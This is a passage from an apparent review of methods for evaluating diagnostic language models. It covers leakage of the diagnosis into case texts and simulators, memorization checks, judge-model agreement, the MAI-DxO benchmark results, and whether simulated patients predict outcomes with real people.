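| Are results from a trained simulator that knows the diagnosis more predictive than real ones? | 8.0 points less accurate | No |
| Does telling a gatekeeper the diagnosis make its results more predictive? | No clear difference (0.7 points) | No |
| Are a gatekeeper's results more predictive than both real ones and ones generated from the complaint alone? | Less than real ones, slightly more than complaint-based ones | No |
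| Does a summary lead a classifier to give the right diagnosis a higher probability than the complaint does? | No clear difference | No |
| Does a tested model score higher if the gatekeeper knows the history and diagnosis, not just the complaint? | No difference | No |
| Are a larger gatekeeper's results more predictive than real ones? | Less predictive | No |
| Do language models diagnose better from summaries and discharge histories than from the presentation-time version? | 11.1 and 18.1 points better | Yes |

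The fourth test failed because of a poorly chosen measure. The classifier that read summaries was right 49.1% of the time, against 35.7% for the one that read complaints, but it was less confident, so the average probabilities were almost equal. Zhu and colleagues kept to their rule and reported the hypothesis as unsupported.

The researchers made the four-way comparison of case texts only after the simulator tests had failed, so its first results were exploratory and could have been a coincidence. They therefore registered the seventh test and ran it on patients whose records the language models had not yet diagnosed. The test succeeded, which makes coincidence unlikely, but these patients came from the same hospital and selection process as the earlier ones. The registrations were also internal and made one at a time, which protects less against selective analysis than a single public plan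 would.

### What the simulator adds

To measure leakage through laboratory results, Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on real results only to identify a patient's diagnosis group. They call these classifiers judges, but the classifiers do not grade answers as a judge model does. They then gave the classifiers simulated results for 460 patients. If a simulator's results contained extra clues to the diagnosis, they should have been easier to classify than real ones.

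Telling the simulator the diagnosis added at most 1.4 percentage points. One likely reason is that the discharge history already revealed most of the diagnosis. A word-counting classifier identified the right group in 55.9% of cases from that history alone, compared with 40.0% for a classifier given all the real examination results. The history did have a small effect on the simulated results, since every simulator tested with both the full file and the complaint alone produced slightly more predictive results from the full file.

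#### Signal retention

Signal retention measures how much of the diagnostic information in real results survives in simulated ones. Let *p*(real) be the average probability that a classifier gives the correct diagnosis group after reading real results, and *p*(sim) the average after reading simulated ones. With 50 groups, chance is 1/50, or 0.02. Then

retention = (*p*(sim) − 0.02) / (*p*(real) − 0.02)

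A value of 1 means the simulated results are as informative as the real ones, and 0 means they are no better than chance. If the averages were 0.22 for real results and 0.07 for simulated ones, retention would be 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%.

The table shows retention when each simulator saw the history and diagnosis but no real results. The two columns are for a simple linear classifier and a more flexible one built from decision trees.

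| Simulator | Type | Linear classifier | Tree-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | Prompted gatekeeper | 16% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Prompted gatekeeper | 32% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Prompted gatekeeper | 27% | 62% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | Prompted gatekeeper | 20% | 49% |
| DiagGym, 7 billion | Trained world model | 72% | 76% |

DiagGym kept more of the signal than gatekeepers up to ten times its size. Its training data may have included some of the same patients, but it did about as well on 225 cases held out of its training. The percentages for the gatekeepers depend heavily on the classifier, so they are better for ranking simulators than for estimating how much information is lost.

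#### Less signal but higher scores

A gatekeeper can lose diagnostic information overall and still help a tested model. The registered agent test was unlikely to detect this because its model hardly used laboratory results, scoring 20.7% with real results and 19.6% with none. Zhu and colleagues then looked at 175 cases from eight groups of diagnoses that doctors usually establish from blood and urine tests, such as kidney failure and urinary tract infection. A larger model used the results in these cases. It ranked the right diagnosis first 4.0 percentage points more often when the gatekeeper had the full file than when the gatekeeper had only the complaint. With the full-file gatekeeper, the right diagnosis was also among the model's top five 8.0 points more often than with real results.

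A possible explanation is that gatekeepers make patients too typical. With the full file, the 32-billion-parameter gatekeeper changed 61% of results that were unexpectedly normal for the disease to abnormal, compared with 39% when it had only the complaint. If the man with cholecystitis had a normal white cell count, as some patients do, a gatekeeper might report a raised one. That value alone could steer the tested model toward an infection, even if the rest of the invented panel carried little information.

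This finding is exploratory because Zhu and colleagues chose the eight groups after the main test and did not correct for the number of comparisons. The same model also served as both gatekeeper and tested model, so it may have been unusually good at interpreting results it had invented itself.

The reassuring result about telling simulators the diagnosis also has limits. It covers only laboratory tests, and a gatekeeper given the diagnosis has much more freedom in wording a scan report than a laboratory result. Zhu and colleagues ran all the simulators on open models because they kept the patient records on their own server. They did not test o4-mini, the proprietary model behind SDBench's gatekeeper.

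### Higher scores, nearly the same ranking

Testing a model on a single reading of a case is easier than testing it on a full workup, but it doesn't show whether the model could make up for limited initial information by ordering tests. Zhu and colleagues therefore let six models make up to eight requests for real examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports.

| Model | Presentation-time version | Benchmark-style summary | Discharge history |
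|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 38.7% | 44.6% | 48.7% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 35.6% | 40.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 33.0% | 41.2% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 29.9% | 38.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 24.6% | 33.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 22.5% | 29.4% | 36.1% |

The summaries still raised accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and the discharge histories raised it by 12.5. Both gaps were smaller than before, so the tests apparently replaced some of the missing information. Questioning the patient might have narrowed the gaps further, but the models could not do this.

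The ranking barely changed because the summaries raised every model's score by a broadly similar amount, between 4.9 and 8.6 points, while the strongest and weakest models were about 16 points apart on the presentation-time version. Only Phi-4 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model changed places. Phi-4 had led by 2.6 points, but the summaries added 3.3 points more to the Qwen model's score than to Phi-4's. Of the 15 pairs among the six models, 14 kept their order and one reversed, giving a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of (14 − 1) / 15, or 0.87.

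A developer can therefore use such a test to choose between models whose scores are far apart, but shouldn't present those scores as the accuracy to expect at the bedside. When two models are within two or three points of each other, a different opening could reverse their order. A model trained on discharge summaries might also gain more from those summaries than these six did. Zhu and colleagues recommend building the opening from information documented at arrival, or at least reporting a presentation-time baseline next to every score.

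### Rare diseases and the patient's own case report

Treatments can also reveal a diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of rare-disease diagnosis by Yang, Liu and colleagues, which showed that language models infer the disease from treatments mentioned in retrospective clinical narratives. If a child's history mentions imiglucerase, a model can infer Gaucher disease, because the drug replaces the enzyme that these patients lack. For the common emergencies in HindAudit, deleting treatment words from the summaries changed the word-counting classifier's accuracy by less than one point. Such clues may matter more for rare diseases, because some have a drug that treats only that disease.

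In rare-disease tests, the diagnosis can also leak through the reference material a diagnostic program consults. In *Observed, Curated, Reused*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied programs that compare a patient's symptoms with disease profiles in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalogue of symptoms. Its curators build these profiles partly from published case reports. If a test uses a patient from one of those reports, the program may be comparing the patient with a profile based on the same patient.

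Ahmed and colleagues followed 991 such cases through successive releases of the catalogue. Their main program's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct disease always comes first, was 0.26 just before the catalogue cited the patient's case report and 0.84 afterwards. When they deleted every entry citing that report from the later release, the score fell to 0.05. This was below 0.26 partly because rival diseases had gained entries in the meantime, and partly because the deletion also removed facts that other papers supported. In an analysis limited to entries that cited only the patient's report, the report's estimated effect was 0.37 instead of 0.79, which is still large enough to change the conclusion of a test.

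The overlap is common in at least one widely used set of cases. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) reports that for 199 of 370 patients, the catalogue's profile of the correct disease cited the patient's own paper. A baseline program ranked the right disease first for 31.7% of these patients and 15.2% of the others. This program is not a language model, but a language model that can search the literature during a test could similarly find the patient's case report.

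### Memorized cases

A language model can also score well because the case was in its training data. Unlike hindsight leakage, this problem would remain even if the triage note were perfectly written. A model that recognizes a published case from its first sentences could name the diagnosis without working it out.

One check is to use cases that became public after the model's training data ended. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest of SDBench's 304 journal cases partly for this reason. The publication year does not always show when a case became public. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) collected 1,372 skin-disease case reports dated 2025 or later and excluded 96 because the report or a preprint was already public before 2025. A language model then turned the remaining reports into questions and removed the diagnosis. A second check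 discarded 457 of the 1,538 questions because they still gave away the answer, so new cases also need screening for leakage.

A model may be less accurate on newer cases because its medical knowledge is outdated, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that it memorized older ones. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on cases from online medical communities and found that 84% of the models did worse on cases dated after their training cutoff. They present this as evidence of contamination, meaning that test cases had entered the training data. But they also found that giving the models current medical information recovered much of the loss, which suggests that outdated knowledge was an important cause.

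Date checks don't help with MIMIC-IV, whose admissions end in 2022. Another option is to test whether a model can recite the records. *EarlyDx* (2026) cut radiology reports off halfway through their findings and asked models to continue them. It compared each continuation with the real ending and, because radiologists use many stock phrases, with an unrelated report. An open model showed almost no sign of recall. The evidence for the proprietary models was inconclusive, because a matching run of twelve tokens (words or parts of words) could still be standard phrasing. This kind of test also can't rule out that a model learned from the records without being able to recite them.

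Keeping some cases private gives a more direct comparison. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety test based on clinical consultations, released 30% of its cases and withheld the rest. The researchers then deliberately gave two systems the released cases and their answers, one in its prompt and the other, a small model, through training. Both did almost perfectly on the released cases and clearly worse on the private ones. A similar gap in another model would be a warning sign that it had seen the released cases, provided the two sets are equally difficult. The comparison would not detect a model that had seen both sets.

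## Scoring the encounter and testing whether the score is stable

An evaluation needs a rule for turning each encounter into a score. The simplest rule counts correct final diagnoses. The score can also include the model's ranked list of alternative diagnoses, the questions it asked, the cost of the medical tests it ordered, and any omission that could have harmed the patient.

### One diagnosis, two scores

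Suppose two models interview the man in the invented case. The first, from the original six-turn encounter, asked about climbing stairs and ordered a CT scan. The second starts with the same two questions. It then asks about earlier attacks, long-term illnesses and operations, examines him, orders all four blood panels and finishes with the ultrasound. Both models diagnose acute cholecystitis.

The table includes a five-item checklist: asking about earlier attacks, past operations and heart symptoms, and ordering pancreatic enzymes and an ultrasound. The costs are based on $300 for the visit, $1,200 for a CT scan, $400 for an ultrasound and $50 for each blood panel.

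| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | Correct | Correct |
| Place of the correct diagnosis in the ranked list | First | First |
| History facts obtained | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Checklist items completed | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Cost | $1,900 | $900 |
| Serious illness it never looked for | Pancreatitis | Heart attack |

An examiner might still prefer the first model, even though the second was cheaper and more thorough, because the first at least asked about the heart and a missed heart attack can kill within hours. A test builder can give dangerous omissions extra weight or fail a model outright for them, but either approach requires someone to decide how much each omission matters.

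### Grading the diagnosis

SDBench, the test that Microsoft AI built from published hospital cases, measures accuracy and cost. Its judge is OpenAI's o3, which has the full case file and a rubric written by physicians. The judge compares each answer with the reference diagnosis and scores it from 1 to 5, considering the disease, its cause, its site in the body, how specific the answer is and whether anything is missing. The examples below apply the rubric to the invented case.

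| Score | Meaning | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same as the reference, or correct and more specific | Acute cholecystitis caused by gallstones |
| 4 | Right disease, with a minor detail missing | Cholecystitis |
| 3 | Right general category with a major error, or an unrelated diagnosis added | Acute cholecystitis and pneumonia |
| 2 | Only superficially similar | Abdominal pain of unknown cause |
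| 1 | Completely wrong | Heart attack |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The judge in the MIRA study required only the right condition, so it would probably have accepted the answer that scores 3 here. The two tests' accuracy figures are therefore not comparable.

To check the judge, physicians at Microsoft AI graded 56 diagnoses from the company's own system and 56 from human doctors. Nori and colleagues compared the grades after reducing them to correct or incorrect. The judge and the physicians disagreed on only five of the 112 answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was 0.70 for the system's answers and 0.87 for the doctors'. The formula is

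κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same number of passes at random.

In a hypothetical set of 56 answers, the judge and the physicians both pass 49, both fail 4 and disagree on 3, with the judge passing one of those three. They agree on 94.6% of the answers. But each passes about nine answers in ten, so they would agree on 82.3% by chance, and kappa is (0.946 − 0.823) / (1 − 0.823), or 0.70. The judge can therefore make very few errors and still have a kappa of 0.70 when nearly all the answers are right. In four of the five real disagreements, the physicians thought the judge had been too strict, so the published accuracies may be slightly low.

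### Putting a price on the workup

Nori and colleagues added costs to discourage models from ordering every scan and biopsy. Each visit costs $300, which covers any number of questions and the physical examination. A test order ends the visit, so a model that goes back and forth between questions and tests is charged for several visits. A language model translates each test order into standard billing codes, and the software looks up the price in a large US health system's 2023 price list. This worked for over 98% of orders, and a language model estimated the prices of the rest.

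The same prices apply to every model and doctor, so they are useful for comparisons, but they only roughly reflect real spending. They also leave out pain, risk and waiting time, so a painful biopsy would count the same as a harmless scan at the same price.

### The MAI-DxO results

MAI-DxO, Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks up to three tests per round. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. Together they decide whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

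The first results appeared in the 2025 preprint by Nori and colleagues. A larger study followed in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reported that in this study MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the very hard journal cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. A Chinese news article, 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), gives the costs and the results for a second set of 325 emergency patients. On these more typical cases, MAI-DxO scored about 80% and the physicians about 47%.

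The table covers only the journal cases. Physicians in the preprint saw the 56 newest of them, while the AI systems did all 304.

| Year | Who or what made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| 2025 | o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
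| 2025 | Several MAI-DxO panels with o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 2026 | Physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO on a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Most of the lead over the physicians comes from the underlying model. The panel added only 4.3 points to GPT-5's accuracy, but it cut the cost by about a third. One patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 without the panel pursued nerve disease and missed the diagnosis. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy.

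The most accurate version of the system scored 83.2% but spent more than the physicians with references. The budget version, the cheapest, spent less than half as much as those physicians and scored only about two points lower.

### Was the comparison with physicians fair?

The preprint's 21 physicians worked in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions and orders into a chat window, with no limit on time or tests. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests per case.

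Banning references made the task harder than ordinary practice, and the later study corrected this. A Korean report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives the physicians' accuracy as 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches. References helped considerably but closed less than a quarter of the gap between the physicians and MAI-DxO.

The choice of doctors for comparison is a more serious problem. The journal publishes these cases because they are difficult and instructive, and a generalist would usually refer such patients. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) pointed out that specialists and hospital teams, who normally handle such cases, took no part in the comparison. Nori and colleagues ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a whole team. The result supports the claim that MAI-DxO outperforms a generalist working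 alone on these cases, but it doesn't show that the system outperforms the care such a patient would receive in a good hospital.

The emergency cases, from MIMIC-IV's emergency module, are a better match for generalists. MAI-DxO's lead fell from 47 points to 33 on these cases, so the journal cases' unusual difficulty may explain part of the original gap, but probably not most of it. Still, the doctors' score of 47% is low for common emergencies. In the emergency-department study that *Science* published in April, two physicians reading real notes scored 70% and 79% by the time of admission. The cases and scoring were different, but working through a simulation may have lowered the accuracy of the physicians in the preprint. They also had a reason to hurry, since the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could.

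Memorization probably does not explain MAI-DxO's lead in the preprint, because the system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, as on the older ones. But no patient in the journal set was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds disease where there is none. A model that always proposed a rare disease would do well on these cases but badly in family practice.

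### Scoring with an examiner's checklist

Accuracy and cost show little about how a model treats or talks to a patient. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) scores these skills with checklists that medical teachers had already written for students. Its test, MedSP1000, has 1,638 cases drawn from peer-reviewed teaching materials for standardized patients, with 24,602 checklist items, or about 15 per case.

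Software divides each case into four files. The tested model gets the opening scene, the patient agent gets the patient's script, and an environment controller gets the examination findings, test results and later events. Only the judge model gets the checklist. When the encounter ends, the judge reads all of it and marks each checklist item as completed or missed. The case score is the share of items completed, and the overall score is the average across cases.

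Twelve clinicians reviewed 100 of the converted cases, with two clinicians per case, and rated them 4.78 out of 5 on average. They also reviewed 100 finished encounters, including the judge's decisions, and 97.7% of their ratings were 4 or 5. These ratings suggest that obvious faults are rare, but they are less precise than a count of how often the judge and a clinician disagreed on an item.

GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models, completing 60.4% of items, while the strongest medical model completed 40.0%. More computing didn't help much. On a subset of cases, GPT-5.5 scored 67.1%, picking the best of several attempts gave 67.8%, and a panel of cooperating agents gave 68.0%. Liang and colleagues conclude that current models are not yet reliable enough for clinical practice.

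The 60.4% figure alone can't establish that, because each item in a case counts equally. If a checklist contains both items, a model loses as many points for forgetting to introduce itself as for forgetting a clot-dissolving drug. Some items also apply only under certain conditions. For example, one stroke checklist includes giving labetalol, a blood pressure drug, if the upper reading is above 185. If the reading is 175, a good doctor wouldn't give the drug, and the judge has to decide whether leaving it out counts as a miss. Scores for students or practising doctors on the same simulated cases would make the models' results easier to interpret.

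### Changing one fact

A model can also score well by giving the standard answer for a type of patient without using the details of the case. Turk (2026) tests for this in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* by changing one fact and running the case again. The Causal Sensitivity Score measures whether the model's recommendations change as they should.

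Turk tested a model's treatment recommendations on 224 cancer cases that specialists had discussed. He wrote 12 kinds of edit in advance, along with the change each should produce. For example, one edit turns a breast cancer from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, so the model should drop drugs that target HER2. A judge model compared the recommendations for the original and edited cases. It gave 1 if the model made the expected change, 0.5 if it only acknowledged the new fact or changed part of the plan, and 0 if it changed nothing.

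In the invented case, a tester could raise the pancreatic enzymes to ten times the normal level. The second model should then diagnose pancreatitis, probably caused by a gallstone. The first model never ordered the enzymes, so its answer would stay the same. In a closed-loop test, this method can detect both a failure to look for a fact and a failure to use it.

Turk compared his measure with a coverage score, which depends mainly on how many of the specialists' agreed treatments a model recommends.

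| Model | Coverage score (place) | Causal Sensitivity Score (place) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 48.0% (6th) | 47.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% (5th) | 43.9% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% (2nd) | 43.2% (3rd) |
| GPT-5 | 61.0% (1st) | 42.7% (4th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5% (3rd) | 39.4% (5th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% (4th) | 30.9% (6th) |

Every model changed rank, and Grok went from last to first. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.49, which is weaker than Turk's description of them as nearly opposite suggests. With six models, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong 36% of the time. The safer conclusion is that a good coverage score doesn't guarantee that a model responds to new facts.

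All six models scored poorly, between 3.9% and 17.2%, when Turk changed whether the patient had had surgery. The edits may partly explain this, because the software might delete the entry for an operation while another part of the chart still implied that it had happened. A careful doctor would suspect a missing entry and keep the treatment plan, but the scoring rule gives 0 for that. Three medical professionals reviewed 49 of the surgery results and flagged 29 as medically incoherent. The models also did badly on the other 20, so the weakness is probably real, but 20 results are too few to show how large it is.

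Turk then let the models look up sections of the chart instead of receiving it all at once. Five of the six improved on the surgery edits, by 2.5 to 20.3 points. GPT-5.4 stayed at 5.0% even though it looked up the same sections as the others, so its problem seems to be using the information rather than finding it.

The score covers only edits that should change the plan. A model that overreacts to every new detail could still score fairly well, so a complete test would also need edits that should leave the plan unchanged. The MIRA researchers tried something similar by having patients repeatedly mention a friend with cancer.

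### When the judge resembles the tested model

Judge models tend to favor their own answers and may also favor those of related models that write in a similar style. The risk is greater for treatment plans and conversations than for a diagnosis of two or three words. In the 2025 preprint, o3 judged a system that ran on o3. The physicians' check showed no sign of favoritism, since the judge was usually too strict when it erred, but the check covered only 56 of the system's answers.

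Turk had GPT-5.4 judge the other five models and Claude Opus 4.7 judge GPT-5.4, so no model graded itself. Because GPT-5.4 had a different judge from the other models, he also had Opus regrade all 4,727 pairs of recommendations. The ranking stayed the same, which is good evidence that bias toward the GPT family did not determine it.

The choice of judge hardly affected the models' order, but it greatly affected how far the worst model trailed the others. Opus was the stricter judge, and the five other models' scores fell by 4 to 7 points. In the original results, GPT-5.4 was 8.5 points behind the next-worst model. With Opus judging both, the gap would be between 1.5 and 4.5 points.

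A test builder can also tune a judge's instructions until the judge agrees with the human graders on the examples at hand, which makes it look more reliable than it is. To avoid this, *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge on conversations that had not been used to tune it. Three resident physicians graded 300 conversations, of which 100 were used to refine the instructions and the other 200 to test the judge after the wording was fixed. As the judge, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority grade on about 88% to 90% of diagnoses, with a kappa of about 0.70 to 0.80.

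A judge that is wrong one time in ten makes models look more alike. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, and the judge rejects a share *r* of correct answers and accepts a share *w* of wrong ones, the measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

If the judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a true accuracy of 80% is measured as 74%, and 70% as 66%, so a real difference of ten points shrinks to eight. If the judge is also biased toward the weaker model's style and accepts 20% of its wrong answers, that model's measured accuracy rises to 69%, and the difference shrinks to five points. The judge's agreement with physicians therefore needs to be checked separately for each tested model, because an overall figure can hide this kind of bias.

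### Replacing the patient agent

The language model that plays the patient could also affect the score. Mohamed and colleagues tested this on 100 cases, with GPT-4o as the doctor and GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-Chat in turn as the patient. Diagnostic accuracy differed by no more than two points.

The design left the patient agent little freedom. Doctors had corrected a 24-field record for each case, and every agent answered from that record under the same rules. It had to give the matching answer if the record contained one and say it was unsure otherwise. The doctor model also requested little information, and in the main experiment GPT-4o's conversations covered only 10.2% of the fields, or two to three per case. A doctor model that asked more questions would depend more on the quality of the patient agent's answers.

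The test was also small, with only 100 cases. If changing the patient agent altered the verdict in 20 of them, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine percentage points either way. Mohamed and colleagues have shown that a change of agent need not matter much when the rules are strict, but not that it never matters or that the ranking of several doctor models would stay the same.

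Changing the patient agent could have a much larger effect in a looser test. Without a disclosure rule, an agent as talkative as the wordiest one in the breathing-problem study could reveal most of the case after one question. Agents also differ in how often they contradict the file and how they fill gaps in it. A large effect in such a test would be compatible with the two-point result, because changing the language model that plays the patient would also change what the tested model learns about the case.

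The patient's manner can affect accuracy more than the choice of language model does. When Mohamed and colleagues kept the facts the same but varied the patient's education, accuracy differed by about seven to eight points between the lowest and highest levels. Accuracy also depends on the number of turns, though it usually leveled off after 6 to 12 turns.

Using several patient agents can reduce dependence on any one of them. *MoBayes* (2026) tests a diagnostic system with three published simulators, including PatientSim and AgentClinic. But each simulator had its own cases, so a difference in scores could come from the patient agent or the cases. Separating the two effects requires testing every model with every patient agent on the same cases.

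Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 66% with one patient agent, and 61% and 57% with another. The second agent makes the test harder, but A leads by four points both times. If B scored 64% with the second agent, the order would reverse, and neither result alone would be a good reason to choose one model over the other. A language model's score also varies from run to run, so the tester should repeat some encounters without changing anything. If A's score moves by three points between identical runs, a three-point change with a new patient agent is no evidence that the agent affects the score.

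## Whether results with simulated patients predict results with people

A model's score can stay stable across repeated runs, a new judge and a new patient agent, but still poorly predict how the model would do with people. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* describes a patient simulator as part of the measuring instrument, because its replies determine what evidence the interviewer gets. Checking that instrument against people raises three questions, each needing a different kind of evidence.

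| Question | In the invented case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent sound like a patient? | Would a reader take its account of the pain for a real man's? | Readers who compare transcripts without knowing which are real |
| Does it behave like one? | Would it forget the amlodipine, or insist on indigestion, as often as such men do? | Many simulated patients set against many real ones |
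| Does a score earned with it predict a score earned with people? | Would a model that diagnoses 80% of such agents diagnose 80% of such men, or at least beat a model that diagnoses 70%? | The same models tested with both |

Audits of the agent's replies against the case file answer none of these, because they check only the facts.

### Sounding like a patient

Simulators can already pass for real patients in writing. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, then built a simulator that models clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

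This result is weak evidence that simulated patients behave like real ones, because each transcript can be convincing even if the patients as a group are unrealistic. Suppose every simulated patient with gallbladder trouble gave the same clear account of pain after a fatty meal. Each conversation would look real, since some patients do talk like that. A reader would have to compare many of them to notice that nobody forgot the meal or blamed a pulled muscle. A reader also can't tell from a transcript what a real patient would have left out.

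Whether scores with simulated patients carry over to people depends on what the tested model learns from the patient and, in some tests, on what the patient then does with the advice. A stilted simulated patient that withholds and reveals the right things could predict human results better than a fluent one that reveals too much.

### A randomized study with people and simulated users

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured both kinds of score on the same scenarios in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The study had 1,298 adult participants in the UK and ten newly written scenarios, with underlying conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined themselves as the patient and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also named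 the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses per group. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches and trusted health sites. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. They then replaced the participants with simulated users, using GPT-4o with a prompt adapted from CRAFT-MD. They ran ten conversations for each scenario and model, or 300 in total.

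| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% in every group | Under 44.2% in every group |
| Simulated users of the same models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using the models did far worse than the models did alone. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times theirs. A simulation that compares models only with one another could not have shown how people using the models compared with the control group, because it has no simulated person using a search engine.

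The simulated users reproduced part of the difficulty real users had in naming conditions, since their score of 60.7% lies between those of real users and the models alone. They reproduced none of the difficulty real users had in choosing the level of care, scoring 57.3%, almost exactly what the models scored alone.

#### Where the people lost accuracy

Information was lost both from person to model and from model to person. During the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, all well below their results when working alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The person added symptoms later in seven of these, but in the other nine the model had only the partial information.

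The second loss came after the model answered, when people chose among the conditions it suggested. The model typically suggested about two conditions, and 34% of its suggestions were correct. People were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones, since 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

A diagnostic test like those in CRAFT-MD and AgentClinic would detect only the first loss, because it scores the model's own diagnosis and nobody has to act on it. The gap between simulated and human users might so be smaller in such a test than in this study. The gap would matter again if the model gave its conclusions directly to patients.

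#### One simulated person, repeated

In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Across the four human groups, 43% of answers were right. If ten people each had a 43% chance of being right, they would all be right or all be wrong less than 1% of the time.

Part of the variation among human participants came from wording. Two participants described symptoms of a brain hemorrhage to a model in very similar messages. The model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. If ten simulated users phrase the problem in nearly the same way, they may all get the right advice, and the tester would not learn that a slight change of wording produces dangerous advice.

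### What a coefficient of 0.33 means

An average that is too high would be less of a problem if simulated users struggled with the same scenarios as people. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model:

human accuracy in a scenario = *a* + *b* × simulated accuracy in that scenario

The coefficient *b* is the slope. A slope of 0.33 means that if simulated users do 10 points better in one scenario than in another, people do 3.3 points better on average. If the slope were 1, people would also do 10 points better on average, and if it were 0, the simulated score would not help predict the human one.

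| Model | Slope for level of care | Slope for naming conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

But a strong relationship can still have a shallow slope. Suppose simulated users score 0% in five scenarios and 100% in the other five, while people score 30% in the first five and 60% in the rest. The slope is 0.30, yet the simulated scores perfectly separate the easy scenarios from the hard ones. Simulated users who are nearly always unanimous will flatten the slope in this way, because their scores will be close to 0% or 100%.

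The correlation, *r*, removes the effect of the different spreads. It can be worked out from the slope, if the margins are ordinary 95% intervals based on ten scenarios:

*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + 8)

Here *t* is the slope divided by its standard error, and the 8 is the number of scenarios minus two. For GPT-4o, the standard error is 0.25 / 2.31, or 0.11, so *t* is about 3 and *r* is about 0.7. The same calculation gives an *r* of roughly 0.6 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Command R+. These correlations are respectable, but with only ten scenarios they are imprecise. For GPT-4o, the plausible range is about 0.2 to 0.9.

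Bean and colleagues call the simulated users weakly predictive of results with people. For choosing the level of care, their data are about equally consistent with simulated users being a fairly useful predictor or a nearly useless one. For naming conditions, the data show no sign of a useful relationship. Exam questions were no better as a predictor, since the models' accuracy on 236 MedQA items about the same conditions was largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models.

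The simulation was an addition to the preregistered plan, the models date from 2024, and the participants were acting out scenarios, not actually ill. Newer models may ask better questions and so draw out more of what people leave out. That would narrow the gap, but only another study with people could show by how much.

### Patients who are all average

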